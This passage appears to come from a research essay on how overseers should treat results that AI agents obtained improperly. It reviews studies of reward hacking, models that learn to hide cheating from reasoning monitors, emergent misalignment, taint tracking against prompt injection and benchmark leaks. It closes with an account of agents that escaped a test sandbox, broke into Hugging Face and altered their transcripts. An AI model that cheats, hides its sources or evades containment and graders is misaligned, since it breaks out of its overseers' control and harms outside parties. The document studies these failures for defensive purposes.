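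An instruction to protect private information can also suppress disclosure. In one scenario in *Trilemma* (2026), the true reason for declining a task was someone's private wish not to work with a colleague. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents revealed the reason. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%, but agents given these instructions also deceived people more. An expense agent has the same conflict if the company tells it never to reveal medical details and also to explain every flag. The company could resolve this by having the agent record the name of each restricted file it used, without the contents, in a field that only the overseer can read.

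Newer models may have less to disclose because they break fewer rules. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would reduce the number of tainted results, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the share that agents disclose.

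### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning shows that it is breaking a rule, training favours attempts in which the model follows the rule, but also attempts in which it breaks the rule without mentioning this in its reasoning.

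In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Having a second model read its reasoning was a good way to catch this cheating. The researchers also tried lowering the reward when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

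In October 2026, Google reported a more recent case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. An overseer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, even though cheating had probably increased.

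Google also compared a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The direction matches OpenAI's result, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because this was a small run outside Google's production models and Google inferred the cheating from features of the solutions.

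These two cases suggest that agents can learn to hide their sources without anyone telling them to, a question the police studies left open. The pattern resembles the change in New York officers' reports after *Mapp*, but training can make attempts that don't disclose their sources more common even if the model doesn't understand the penalty or intend to deceive anyone.

Even when nobody penalises disclosure, models don't automatically learn to disclose. Young notes that Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. If the grader scores only the answer, disclosing the hint earns nothing extra.

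### What rewarding a tainted result teaches

If a developer gives full marks for every correct flag, an agent that opens medical files will score better than one that stays within its permissions. Training will then encourage the agent to open those files, and may also encourage other misconduct.

The best-known evidence comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

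The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The cheating earned the same reward both times, so the reward alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour. That seems to depend on whether the model learns that breaking a rule earns reward or only that a permitted method does.

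Other experiments have found that misconduct spreads from one kind to another:

- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.
- In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on cheating that did minor harm raised successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer.

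Researchers call the permissive line "inoculation prompting". A strong version in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps the developers find faults in their tests. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the line ties the cheating to an unusual prompt, so less of it carries over to normal use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt invited it, and almost never once the researchers removed the invitation. The method of giving permission seems to matter, though, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that training a model on specially written documents did not provide the same protection.

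The expense company can't use this method to excuse its agent, because telling the agent that it may read medical files would not make the access lawful or restore the employee's privacy. A developer could use the method when training an agent on invented medical files, since permission to read those would be genuine. The developer should then test the agent with realistic instructions, because a vague one such as "use whatever you need" might resemble the permission given in training closely enough to bring the habit back.

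### Discarding, withholding reward and punishing disclosure

A company that says it doesn't tolerate tainted results could mean any of three policies, which have very different effects on what a model learns. It could discard the result, which stops people from using it but doesn't affect the model unless the decision feeds into training. It could give the model no reward in training for a tainted result. Or it could punish disclosure, lowering the model's score for mentioning the improper input in its reasoning or report.

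Developers can easily punish disclosure by accident. Suppose a developer withholds reward whenever it learns, from the log or from the agent's report, that the agent used a medical file. The rule is meant to penalize using the file, but an agent that reports the use always loses the reward, while an agent that doesn't report it loses the reward only if the developer finds the use in the log.

The table shows the average training score under four policies. A correct flag scores 1. The scores use the same invented figures as the calculation on deterrence: the receipts and the ledger are enough in 80% of cases, and the log reveals improper access 30% of the time.

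| Training policy | Agent leaves the file closed | Agent uses the file and reports it | Agent uses the file and omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the flag but score it as usual | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| No score if the log shows access | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No score if the log or the report shows access | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| No score if the log shows unreported access; score a clean re-run if the agent reports it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

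Under the first policy, training favours opening the file even though the company never uses the flag. The second policy favours leaving the file closed and gives no incentive for or against disclosure. The third strongly encourages an agent that has already used the file not to disclose it. Under the fourth, an agent does better by reporting the access than by omitting it, because an agent that reports still gets credit for what it could have found properly.

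The fourth policy is less effective when proper work often fails. If the receipts and the ledger are enough in only half the cases, reporting scores 0.5 and omitting still scores 0.7. The developer would then have to improve the log or subtract at least another 0.67 points each time it reveals unreported access. The policy also gives an agent that reports opening the file the same score as one that never opened it. It therefore also needs a restricted credential, or a deduction for reported access that is smaller than the expected loss from hiding it.

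No experiment described here has tested the fourth policy directly, but some offer indirect support. The OpenAI and Google runs show what happens when disclosure lowers the model's reward, and Google's comparison run suggests that disclosure can persist through training when the grader doesn't see the reasoning. A direct test would train copies of the same model under each policy, on tasks with invented restricted files and complete logs, and compare how often the copies open the files and how often they report doing so.

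Training can also discourage disclosure without an explicit penalty. Some developers train new models on examples of earlier work that customers accepted. Suppose 100 runs used a medical file improperly and, as in Ozer and Nti's experiment, 27 of the reports disclose this. If customers discard those 27 reports and accept the rest, the training examples will include 73 runs that used the file without disclosing it and none that disclosed it. To avoid this, the developer would have to filter the examples by the access log instead of by customers' decisions.

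Threats seem to help less than clear instructions. Ozer and Nti told some of their agents that a human auditor would review every file change, but this had no statistically reliable effect on cheating. When they instead added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, cheating stopped in all 280 episodes, including those with models that had cheated most of the time. Lee and colleagues' results also support putting the rule in the task itself. The company can't assume that the agent will follow a confidentiality policy stored elsewhere, so it should block the agent's access to medical files and also tell it directly not to open them.

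Even a developer that never penalises disclosure shouldn't rely on written reasoning alone. Models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning, and researchers may not find out until later. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. If reasoning becomes harder to monitor, a rule that depends on agents admitting what they did will catch fewer tainted results, and only those from agents that disclosed.

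## Tracing inputs and re-running the work without them

To find out whether the medical-leave file affected the expense agent's flag, an overseer can track the file's contents through the agent's work, or repeat the work without the file and see whether the agent raises the flag again. The legal exceptions depend both on what happened, which tracking describes, and on what would have happened without the file, which repeating the work estimates.

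### Sources, sinks and labels

Taint tracking comes from software security. Developers list the places where sensitive or untrusted data enters a system, called sources, and the actions that such data should not reach unchecked, called sinks. The system labels all data from a source, and propagation rules copy the label to anything computed from it. If a program adds a labelled number to an unlabelled one, the sum gets the label. When labelled data reaches a sink, the system blocks the action or records it. In the expense case, the source would be the folder of medical files and the sink the tool that records a decision on a claim.

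Most tracking systems for agents are designed to stop prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page takes control of the agent. They label such text as untrusted. The same methods can label data, such as the medical file, as confidential.

The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference: the output is the same whatever the restricted input's value. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so for agents the property has to be about probabilities. Let X be the permitted input, R the restricted input and Y the output. Noninterference requires that, for every output y, every permitted input x, and any two values r and r′ of the restricted input:

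P(Y = y | X = x, R = r) = P(Y = y | X = x, R = r′)

Here X is the receipt and the ledger, and R is the medical file. The chance of a flag must be the same whether the file shows a hospital stay, a dental appointment or nothing. Under this definition, an approval that follows a blank file is also tainted if a hospital stay would have led the agent to reject the claim, because the approval then depends on the file.

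### Why language models break ordinary tracking

In an ordinary program, each instruction shows which values went into a result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model reads its whole context as one stream of text that may mix several sources. The model's output carries no record of which parts of the context it drew on.

Comparing the output with the source, instead of tracing inputs, often fails to show whether the source was used. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that software that searches for patterns such as names and numbers misses conclusions a model has derived from private records. Measures of similar meaning work poorly on short or restructured outputs. For example, the expense agent may output only the word "reject", which doesn't resemble a medical certificate.

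An input can also steer the agent without appearing in the result. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, had a small model answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and re-ran the search from that point. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party, then searched for her name and found the party elsewhere. It needed the first passage to know whom to search for.

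About 36% of the 23,322 cases followed this pattern, or 27% with a different measure of a document's usefulness. Fixing the model's settings reduced random variation but did not eliminate it, so chance may explain some of these cases.

The medical file could work the same way, by prompting the agent to look up the restaurant's opening hours. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. The file would have influenced the flag, but only the opening hours would support it, so a report that listed only supporting evidence would not show that the agent had used the file.

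### Labelling data during the work

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that labels each response without working out what the model used. Each response gets the combined labels of everything in the model's context. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the expenses team and the leave office may both read a receipt, but only the leave office may read the medical file, then only the leave office may read a conclusion drawn from both.

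Before each tool call, Fides checks the labels against a fixed rule, which would block the flag from reaching the expenses team. The results of a tool call also inherit the label of the decision to make the call, so if the agent looked up opening hours after reading the file, those hours would carry the medical label.

Fides does not guarantee noninterference, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. Fides controls where labelled data goes, but not what people can infer from the agent's sequence of actions. If the agent looks up opening hours only for employees who were in hospital, anyone who can see the lookups can work out who was ill.

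CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses a privileged model to turn the user's request into a plan and a quarantined model to read the untrusted content (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). Each piece of data carries "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may receive it. Software checks these before each tool call.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in this approach. CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but not when the program reads a secret and leaves the variable unchanged. Suppose every claim starts as "pay", and the program changes it to "reject" if the medical file shows a hospital stay. A rejected claim gets the medical label, but a claim left at "pay" doesn't, even though it reveals that the file showed no hospital stay.

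Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents that closes this gap, with a machine-checked proof that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The language also can't correct a label that is missing at the start, for example on a copy of the leave records in an old spreadsheet.

### Auditing the record afterwards

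NeuroTaint looks for tainted outputs after the agent has finished. Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe how it builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and memory, then examines each sink that a source might have affected. It tries four comparisons in turn:

- whether a unique code planted in the source reappears
- whether the two texts share wording
- whether they have similar meanings
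- whether the output resembles any single passage of the source

If none of these matches, NeuroTaint checks for steering. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action, given the agent's history with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, 200 of them designed so that tainted content would reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint caught 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides caught 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint caught 37 of the 40 scenarios that depended on steering.

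These results probably make NeuroTaint look better than it is. Its developers wrote the scenarios and based the correct answers on how they had designed each one, without re-running the agent to confirm that the source made a difference. Also, Fides was built to block risky flows, and false alarms are more tolerable for that purpose than in an audit.

The steering check has another weakness, because it relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that claims about why an agent acted should rest on re-runs, or on a method validated against them. NeuroTaint's audit takes about a quarter of a second per step, so a company could use it to choose which results to re-run.

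### Too many labels, and lost ones

Labelling everything that follows an improper read is safe but wasteful. Suppose the expense agent processes all 400 claims in one conversation and opens the medical file at claim 37. The simplest version of the Fides rule would label that claim and every later one, 364 in total, even if the file affected only one.

Label checks reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Costa and colleagues found that with the checks on, a basic agent's success fell from 93% to 20% on messaging tasks and from 99% to 38% on banking tasks. Fides, also with the checks on, completed 48% of the messaging tasks and 53% of the banking tasks. These tests used GPT-4o, and a stronger model did better. Newer designs still complete fewer tasks with the checks on. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*,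 report that turning on label checks reduced their agent's success on AgentDojo from 53% to 29%.

Fides limits the spread by storing labelled data under a variable name, so that the main model sees only the name. A separate model can answer a narrow question about the contents, and the company may allow a yes-or-no answer into the main conversation because an attacker can do little with one word. But this exception doesn't suit improper inputs. The answer to "Was the employee in hospital that evening?" is also one word, and it is all the agent needs to misuse the file. Labels that measure how much information an output carries, an idea from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, would understate the breach for the same reason.

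A simpler remedy is to start a fresh conversation for each claim, which would confine the label to claim 37 unless the agent carries something over. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that better system design reduces over-tainting without eliminating it, and concluded that agents also need declassification, an authorised way to remove a label. For the expense company, removing the label from the flag would amount to deciding to keep the result, so the overseer would still have to make that decision.

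The opposite problem arises when an agent saves a summary of its work to memory. After reading the medical file, it might write "check this employee's August dinners carefully". The note contains no medical information, and next month's agent may take it for an ordinary instruction.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, 2026) tested how often summaries lose their source in this way. In one test on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 99% of the memories that a small model wrote presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure. Only 8% of the cases led to an unauthorised action, so counting those actions would have missed most of the lost sources.

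They propose that the platform record each memory's source where the model cannot alter it. A memory drawn from several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one, and only a recorded approval for a specific action can raise it. No unauthorised high-risk action was carried out in the main tests, but forging 10% of the approval records let 9% of attacks succeed. An overseer who relies on source labels therefore also has to protect the records behind them. Wang and colleagues found few agent systems that report any protection against tampering.

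### How to do a clean re-run

Re-running avoids the need to follow every path through the model. The overseer removes the input and observes whether the conclusion changes:

1. Find the improper read in the log, and restore the files, databases, conversation and stored memory to their state just before it.
2. Remove the agent's access to the medical files, and delete everything derived from them, including notes, summaries and copies.
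3. Decide how many times to run the agent, what counts as the same result, and how many matches would justify keeping it.
4. Let the same model continue from the restored state that many times, in separate copies.
5. Do the same number of control runs with the medical file still available.
6. Ask a reviewer who has not seen the original flag to record what each clean run concluded. Only then compare those conclusions with the original. Someone else should review the control runs, which may mention the hospital.

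The blind review in step 6 matters because people and models struggle to ignore what they have seen, as the experiments on judges and models showed.

Restoring the earlier state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 task states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The snapshots passed every identity check, but runs restored from them diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the fault. But the final outcomes never differed, and the test used a fixed script, so it doesn't show how often such faults would change a model's conclusion.

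Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a stricter method to test whether models can repair failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. They replay every recorded action and confirm that the environment responds exactly as before. They then change one action, let the agent continue five times, and compare the results with five continuations from the original action. They need this control because restarting an agent can itself change the outcome. Of 143 candidate runs, only 103 reached their original outcome in at least four of five restarts.

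The overseer also has to choose what the agent sees in place of the file. A neutral placeholder like NeuroTaint's, such as "No relevant information found", could lead the expense agent to believe the employee was at work. An "access denied" message for one employee could suggest there is something to hide. The company should remove the whole folder from the agent's view, as a proper credential would have done.

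If the agent read the same fact in two improper places, the overseer has to remove both at once. Suppose the hospital stay appears in the medical file and in an old spreadsheet. Removing either alone might leave the flag unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. NeuroTaint's steering check could make this mistake because it replaces one source at a time.

A re-run without the improperly used data may take a different path from the original. In a test on web-browsing agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a model had chosen and re-ran the model. At the next step, the model chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. Reviewers should therefore compare the runs' conclusions about the claim, not the steps that led to them.

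### How many matches are enough

Suppose the company does 20 clean re-runs and 17 of them flag the dinner. The estimated chance that the agent would have flagged it without the medical file is 85%, but 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such proportions with a Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

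[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 flags in 20 runs, this gives about 64% to 95%. The table shows how the interval changes with other results.

| Clean re-runs that flag the claim | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |

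The majority in *Nix* asked whether lawful discovery was more likely than not. An overseer could apply that test to the estimate and accept 11 flags in 20. It is fairer to require the lower end of the interval to exceed 50%, because the company caused the uncertainty and can easily reduce it with more runs. The minimum is then 15 flags in 20, so 17 is enough.

Justice Brennan's "clear and convincing" standard has no agreed percentage. If an overseer sets it at 75%, 17 flags in 20 would fall short but 85 in 100 would pass, because the larger sample gives more certainty that the true rate is above 75%.

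The company has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it could keep running the agent until the agent flagged the claim, it would usually get a flag even with weak evidence. An agent with only a 20% chance of flagging the dinner in each run has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

A threshold also favours the company slightly. If many claims each have an 85% clean rate, lawful work would miss 15% of them, but a company that passes the threshold keeps every flag. The company could instead agree to accept the result of a single clean re-run for each claim, which would return it to its lawful position on average.

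The control runs separately test whether the file affected the flag at all. Suppose the agent flags the dinner in all 20 of them, compared with 17 of the clean runs. If the file made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the company can't tell whether the file mattered. It may still keep the flag, because the clean runs suggest the agent would probably have raised it anyway.

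The company should also test the agent on some honest claims. If it flags 16 of 20 honest dinner claims, its flags are nearly useless, and staff would probably have ignored this flag without the medical file.

### What a re-run cannot remove

The decision to recheck a claim may itself result from the improperly read data. If the company tells the agent to recheck only this dinner, it is still using the medical file to choose which claim to examine. The re-run should therefore use the original instructions and cover all the work that remained after the improper read. This also tests whether an agent that had already approved the claim would have returned to it unprompted.

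The environment may also have changed. The restaurant may have altered its website, or the model's provider may have withdrawn the version the agent used. Shah notes that the outputs of models run by a provider can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An overseer should therefore start the re-run soon and use the control runs to check whether the original flag still appears when the file is available.

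Some actions can't be undone. If the agent emailed the employee about the hospital stay, restoring the company's files won't make the employee forget the email. Shah's method replaces real tools that have side effects with simulated ones. The expense company could play back recorded responses, but in a clean run the agent might ask the restaurant a question it didn't ask in the original, and there would be no response to play back.

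Removing a file doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the company trained the model on last year's flags, including some based on medical files, every re-run would still be influenced by that training. The company could check for this by repeating the clean runs with an invented employee's name on the same receipt. If the flag rate fell from 85% to 30%, the model would probably have learned something about the real employee. But this test can't detect a general pattern learned from improper data, such as flagging a certain type of receipt more often, because that would affect both names equally.

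### Which exceptions each method can support

| Exception | Tracking | Clean re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Can show that another checker did not receive the file and did not start because of it | Usually cannot, because they happen after the breach and because of it |
| Inevitable discovery | Cannot, because it records only what happened | Can estimate whether the agent's own work would have found the problem |
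| Attenuation | Can show the time and steps between the breach and the result, but not the company's fault | Cannot |
| Redaction | Can identify which reasons came from the file | Can show whether the agent reaches the same conclusion without them |
| Good faith | Cannot show what the company reasonably believed | Cannot |

Clean re-runs are most useful as evidence of inevitable discovery, meaning that the company would have reached the same result without the improperly used data. The agent was already working through the batch, so the company doesn't have to prove that the agent would have done the work. But if the company argues that a different check would have produced the result, such as next week's reconciliation with card statements, it has to test that check instead.

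A re-run might sometimes qualify as an independent source. Under *Murray*, what investigators learned from the breach must not have prompted the second search or affected the decision to allow it. Suppose the company had already set its system to re-run the affected work after any unauthorised read, whatever the file contained. The access itself would then trigger the re-run, and the hospital stay would play no part in the decision. Justice Marshall wanted proof that a court could check, and an automatic job set up before the breach would come close to providing it.

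## How tainted results from AI agents have been handled

Most public decisions about tainted agent results come from people who test models. An agent with web access can come across the answers to a test it is taking, and the testers must then decide what score to publish. Companies that use agents for everyday work rarely have to explain such decisions, so much less is known about what they do.

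### Leaked answers on a web-search test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can find information online. If someone has posted the answers on the web, an agent may find those instead of working them out. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method for detecting this and found tainted answers that its earlier checks had missed.

Anthropic corrected the results in two ways, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. When one agent had worked alone, Anthropic found three tainted answers and marked them wrong without repeating the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When one agent had delegated the research to others, Anthropic found eleven tainted answers, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

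Both scores happened to fall by three questions. If Anthropic had marked all eleven answers wrong, the second score would have been about 85.94%. If the three single-agent answers had survived a re-run at the same rate as the eleven, two would still have counted as correct and the first score would have been about 83.9%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, reports similar corrections. Anthropic marked nine single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It also found eleven tainted answers from the multi-agent version, but that score fell by only seven questions, from 82.62% to 82.07%. If Anthropic re-ran the eleven as it did for Opus, four stayed correct, which together with the eight from Opus makes 12 of 22. In that case, marking every tainted answer wrong would have understated the models' results by 12 questions, and keeping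 every one would have overstated them by 10.

Anthropic scored each affected question by a single clean re-run, which on average gives the score the model would have earned without the leaks. Marking the answers wrong takes less compute, and with only three of 1,266 answers affected, the choice hardly changes the score. However, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so its results for other setups may still include leaked answers.

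Anthropic used the stricter rule for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. It blocked a list of websites and had another Claude model read every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answer on a page about the exam. Staff checked the suspicious cases by hand and scored the confirmed ones as incorrect. In February, three newly detected cases lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

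### Three scores from the same runs

The choice of rule mattered far more when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

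| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

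Dropping tainted runs can bias the result, even though it may seem neutral. Suppose the expense company tests its agent on 60 claims known to be false. The agent catches 50, eight of them with the help of medical files. The company then re-runs those eight without the files, and the agent catches five.

| Treatment of the eight tainted catches | Claims caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 42 of 60 | 70% |
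| Use the results of the re-run | 47 of 60 | 78% |
| Drop from the data | 42 of 52 | 81% |
| Count as successes | 50 of 60 | 83% |

The eight claims were harder than average, so dropping them makes the agent look better than the re-run does. An agent has more reason to take a shortcut on a hard task, so this bias is probably common.

Apart from random variation, counting cheating as failure gives a lower limit on what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success gives an upper limit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two limits were too far apart to be useful. METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

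Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate of a model's ability. This is cautious on a leaderboard, where the main risk is overstating what a model can do, but less cautious in a safety test, where the main risk is missing a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the grading software has failed the task, but recording only the failure would leave out its demonstrated ability to break into software.

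### Audits of leaderboards

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warned that cheating on agent benchmarks was already becoming a problem for evaluators and could get worse as models improve. It encouraged evaluators to use AI to review transcripts, to check both whether an agent solved a task and how.

Yang (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, audited nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on public tests. For each setup, Yang checked whether the model might have seen the answers in training, found them during the test, or received them from the software around it. Yang could not rule out any of these 27 possible leaks and confirmed incidents in four of the nine setups.

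But Yang does not claim that the leaks raised anyone's score. A route that an agent could have used is much weaker evidence than a record that the agent used it. Yang argues that stronger claims need evidence of where the information came from, a fair comparison with unaffected tasks, and a scoring method that someone has checked. Likewise, the expense agent's open credential doesn't show that the agent read any medical file.

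*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, audited each of the 2,912 runs by 14 models and reduced eight scores to zero. In six of those runs the model had looked up a design instead of producing one, and in two it had broken a rule about declared workspace memory. The largest effect on any model's average was 0.13 percentage points, and no model changed rank.

The organisers could not tell how much the two memory violations had contributed to the scores, so giving those runs zero was closer to a penalty for breaking the rule than a correction of the measurement. Attempts to download material or search for the benchmark were reported separately and did not count as exploits. All the command-line downloads failed, and none of the searches returned task material.

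The public benchmark Terminal-Bench has different rules for misconduct by a model and misconduct by the people who submit it. If a model exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, that run scores zero. If the submitter alters the test or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the organisers take down the whole submission and decide case by case whether to allow another.

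They have applied these rules to several companies:

- ForgeCode's agent had copied solutions from the internet into a file of instructions for itself. The organisers gave those runs zero.
- QuantFlow had uploaded the test files along with its agent and said this was an accident. The organisers removed its submission but invited it to try again.
- OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard, and it later apologised publicly.

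QuantFlow's explanation therefore affected whether it could return, but did not save its results. Under *Leon*, by contrast, an honest mistake lets the prosecution keep the evidence. Terminal-Bench also requires a full record of every successful run, so a submitter who cannot show how an agent succeeded gets no credit. An AI judge checks these records for loopholes, and submitters can challenge its findings.

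### Why evaluators exclude results

Evaluators exclude tainted results mainly to keep their measurements valid, since an agent that gives a leaked answer hasn't shown that it could have found the answer by research. Deterrence is a different reason to exclude them, and it leads to different decisions.

Whether an agent was at fault matters for deterrence, but not for the validity of its result. An agent that finds a leaked answer by accident during an ordinary search has shown no more research ability than one that went looking for the answer key.

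A clean re-run also fully solves the validity problem, so Anthropic had no reason to withhold credit for the eight answers that Opus found again without the leaks. Someone trying to deter cheating might still withhold it, because removing only the gains from the leak may not be enough to discourage cheating. Terminal-Bench's removal of whole submissions looks more like deterrence, because the submitter also loses any honest results.

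An evaluator concerned only with validity would ignore many serious breaches. If an agent read a stranger's medical records while answering a question about football, its answer would still fairly measure its research ability, but the breach would need a separate response.

A company should therefore be careful about treating benchmark rules as a precedent for live work. An evaluator loses very little by marking a tainted answer wrong, because nobody needed the answer, but the expense company needs to know whether the dinner took place.

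### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access.

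The agents got out, set up an unauthorised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. An unreleased research model had done most of it, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

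OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag was not enough, and they expected the grader to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it.

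Agents that had seen their flag improperly were called "poisoned" on the message board. They expected the grader to reject them even if they later appeared to obtain the flag properly. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. Prosecutors took similar precautions to avoid Oliver North's testimony, but the agents were trying to get improper results past a grader.

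Some agents also tried to hide where their answers came from, including by altering their own transcripts. METR found alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. It also found little sign that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so it would have counted the agents' improperly obtained flags as successes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that the attack did not improve their scores. Many continued for days because they expected a check that did not exist.

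### What the agents' behaviour suggests about exclusion

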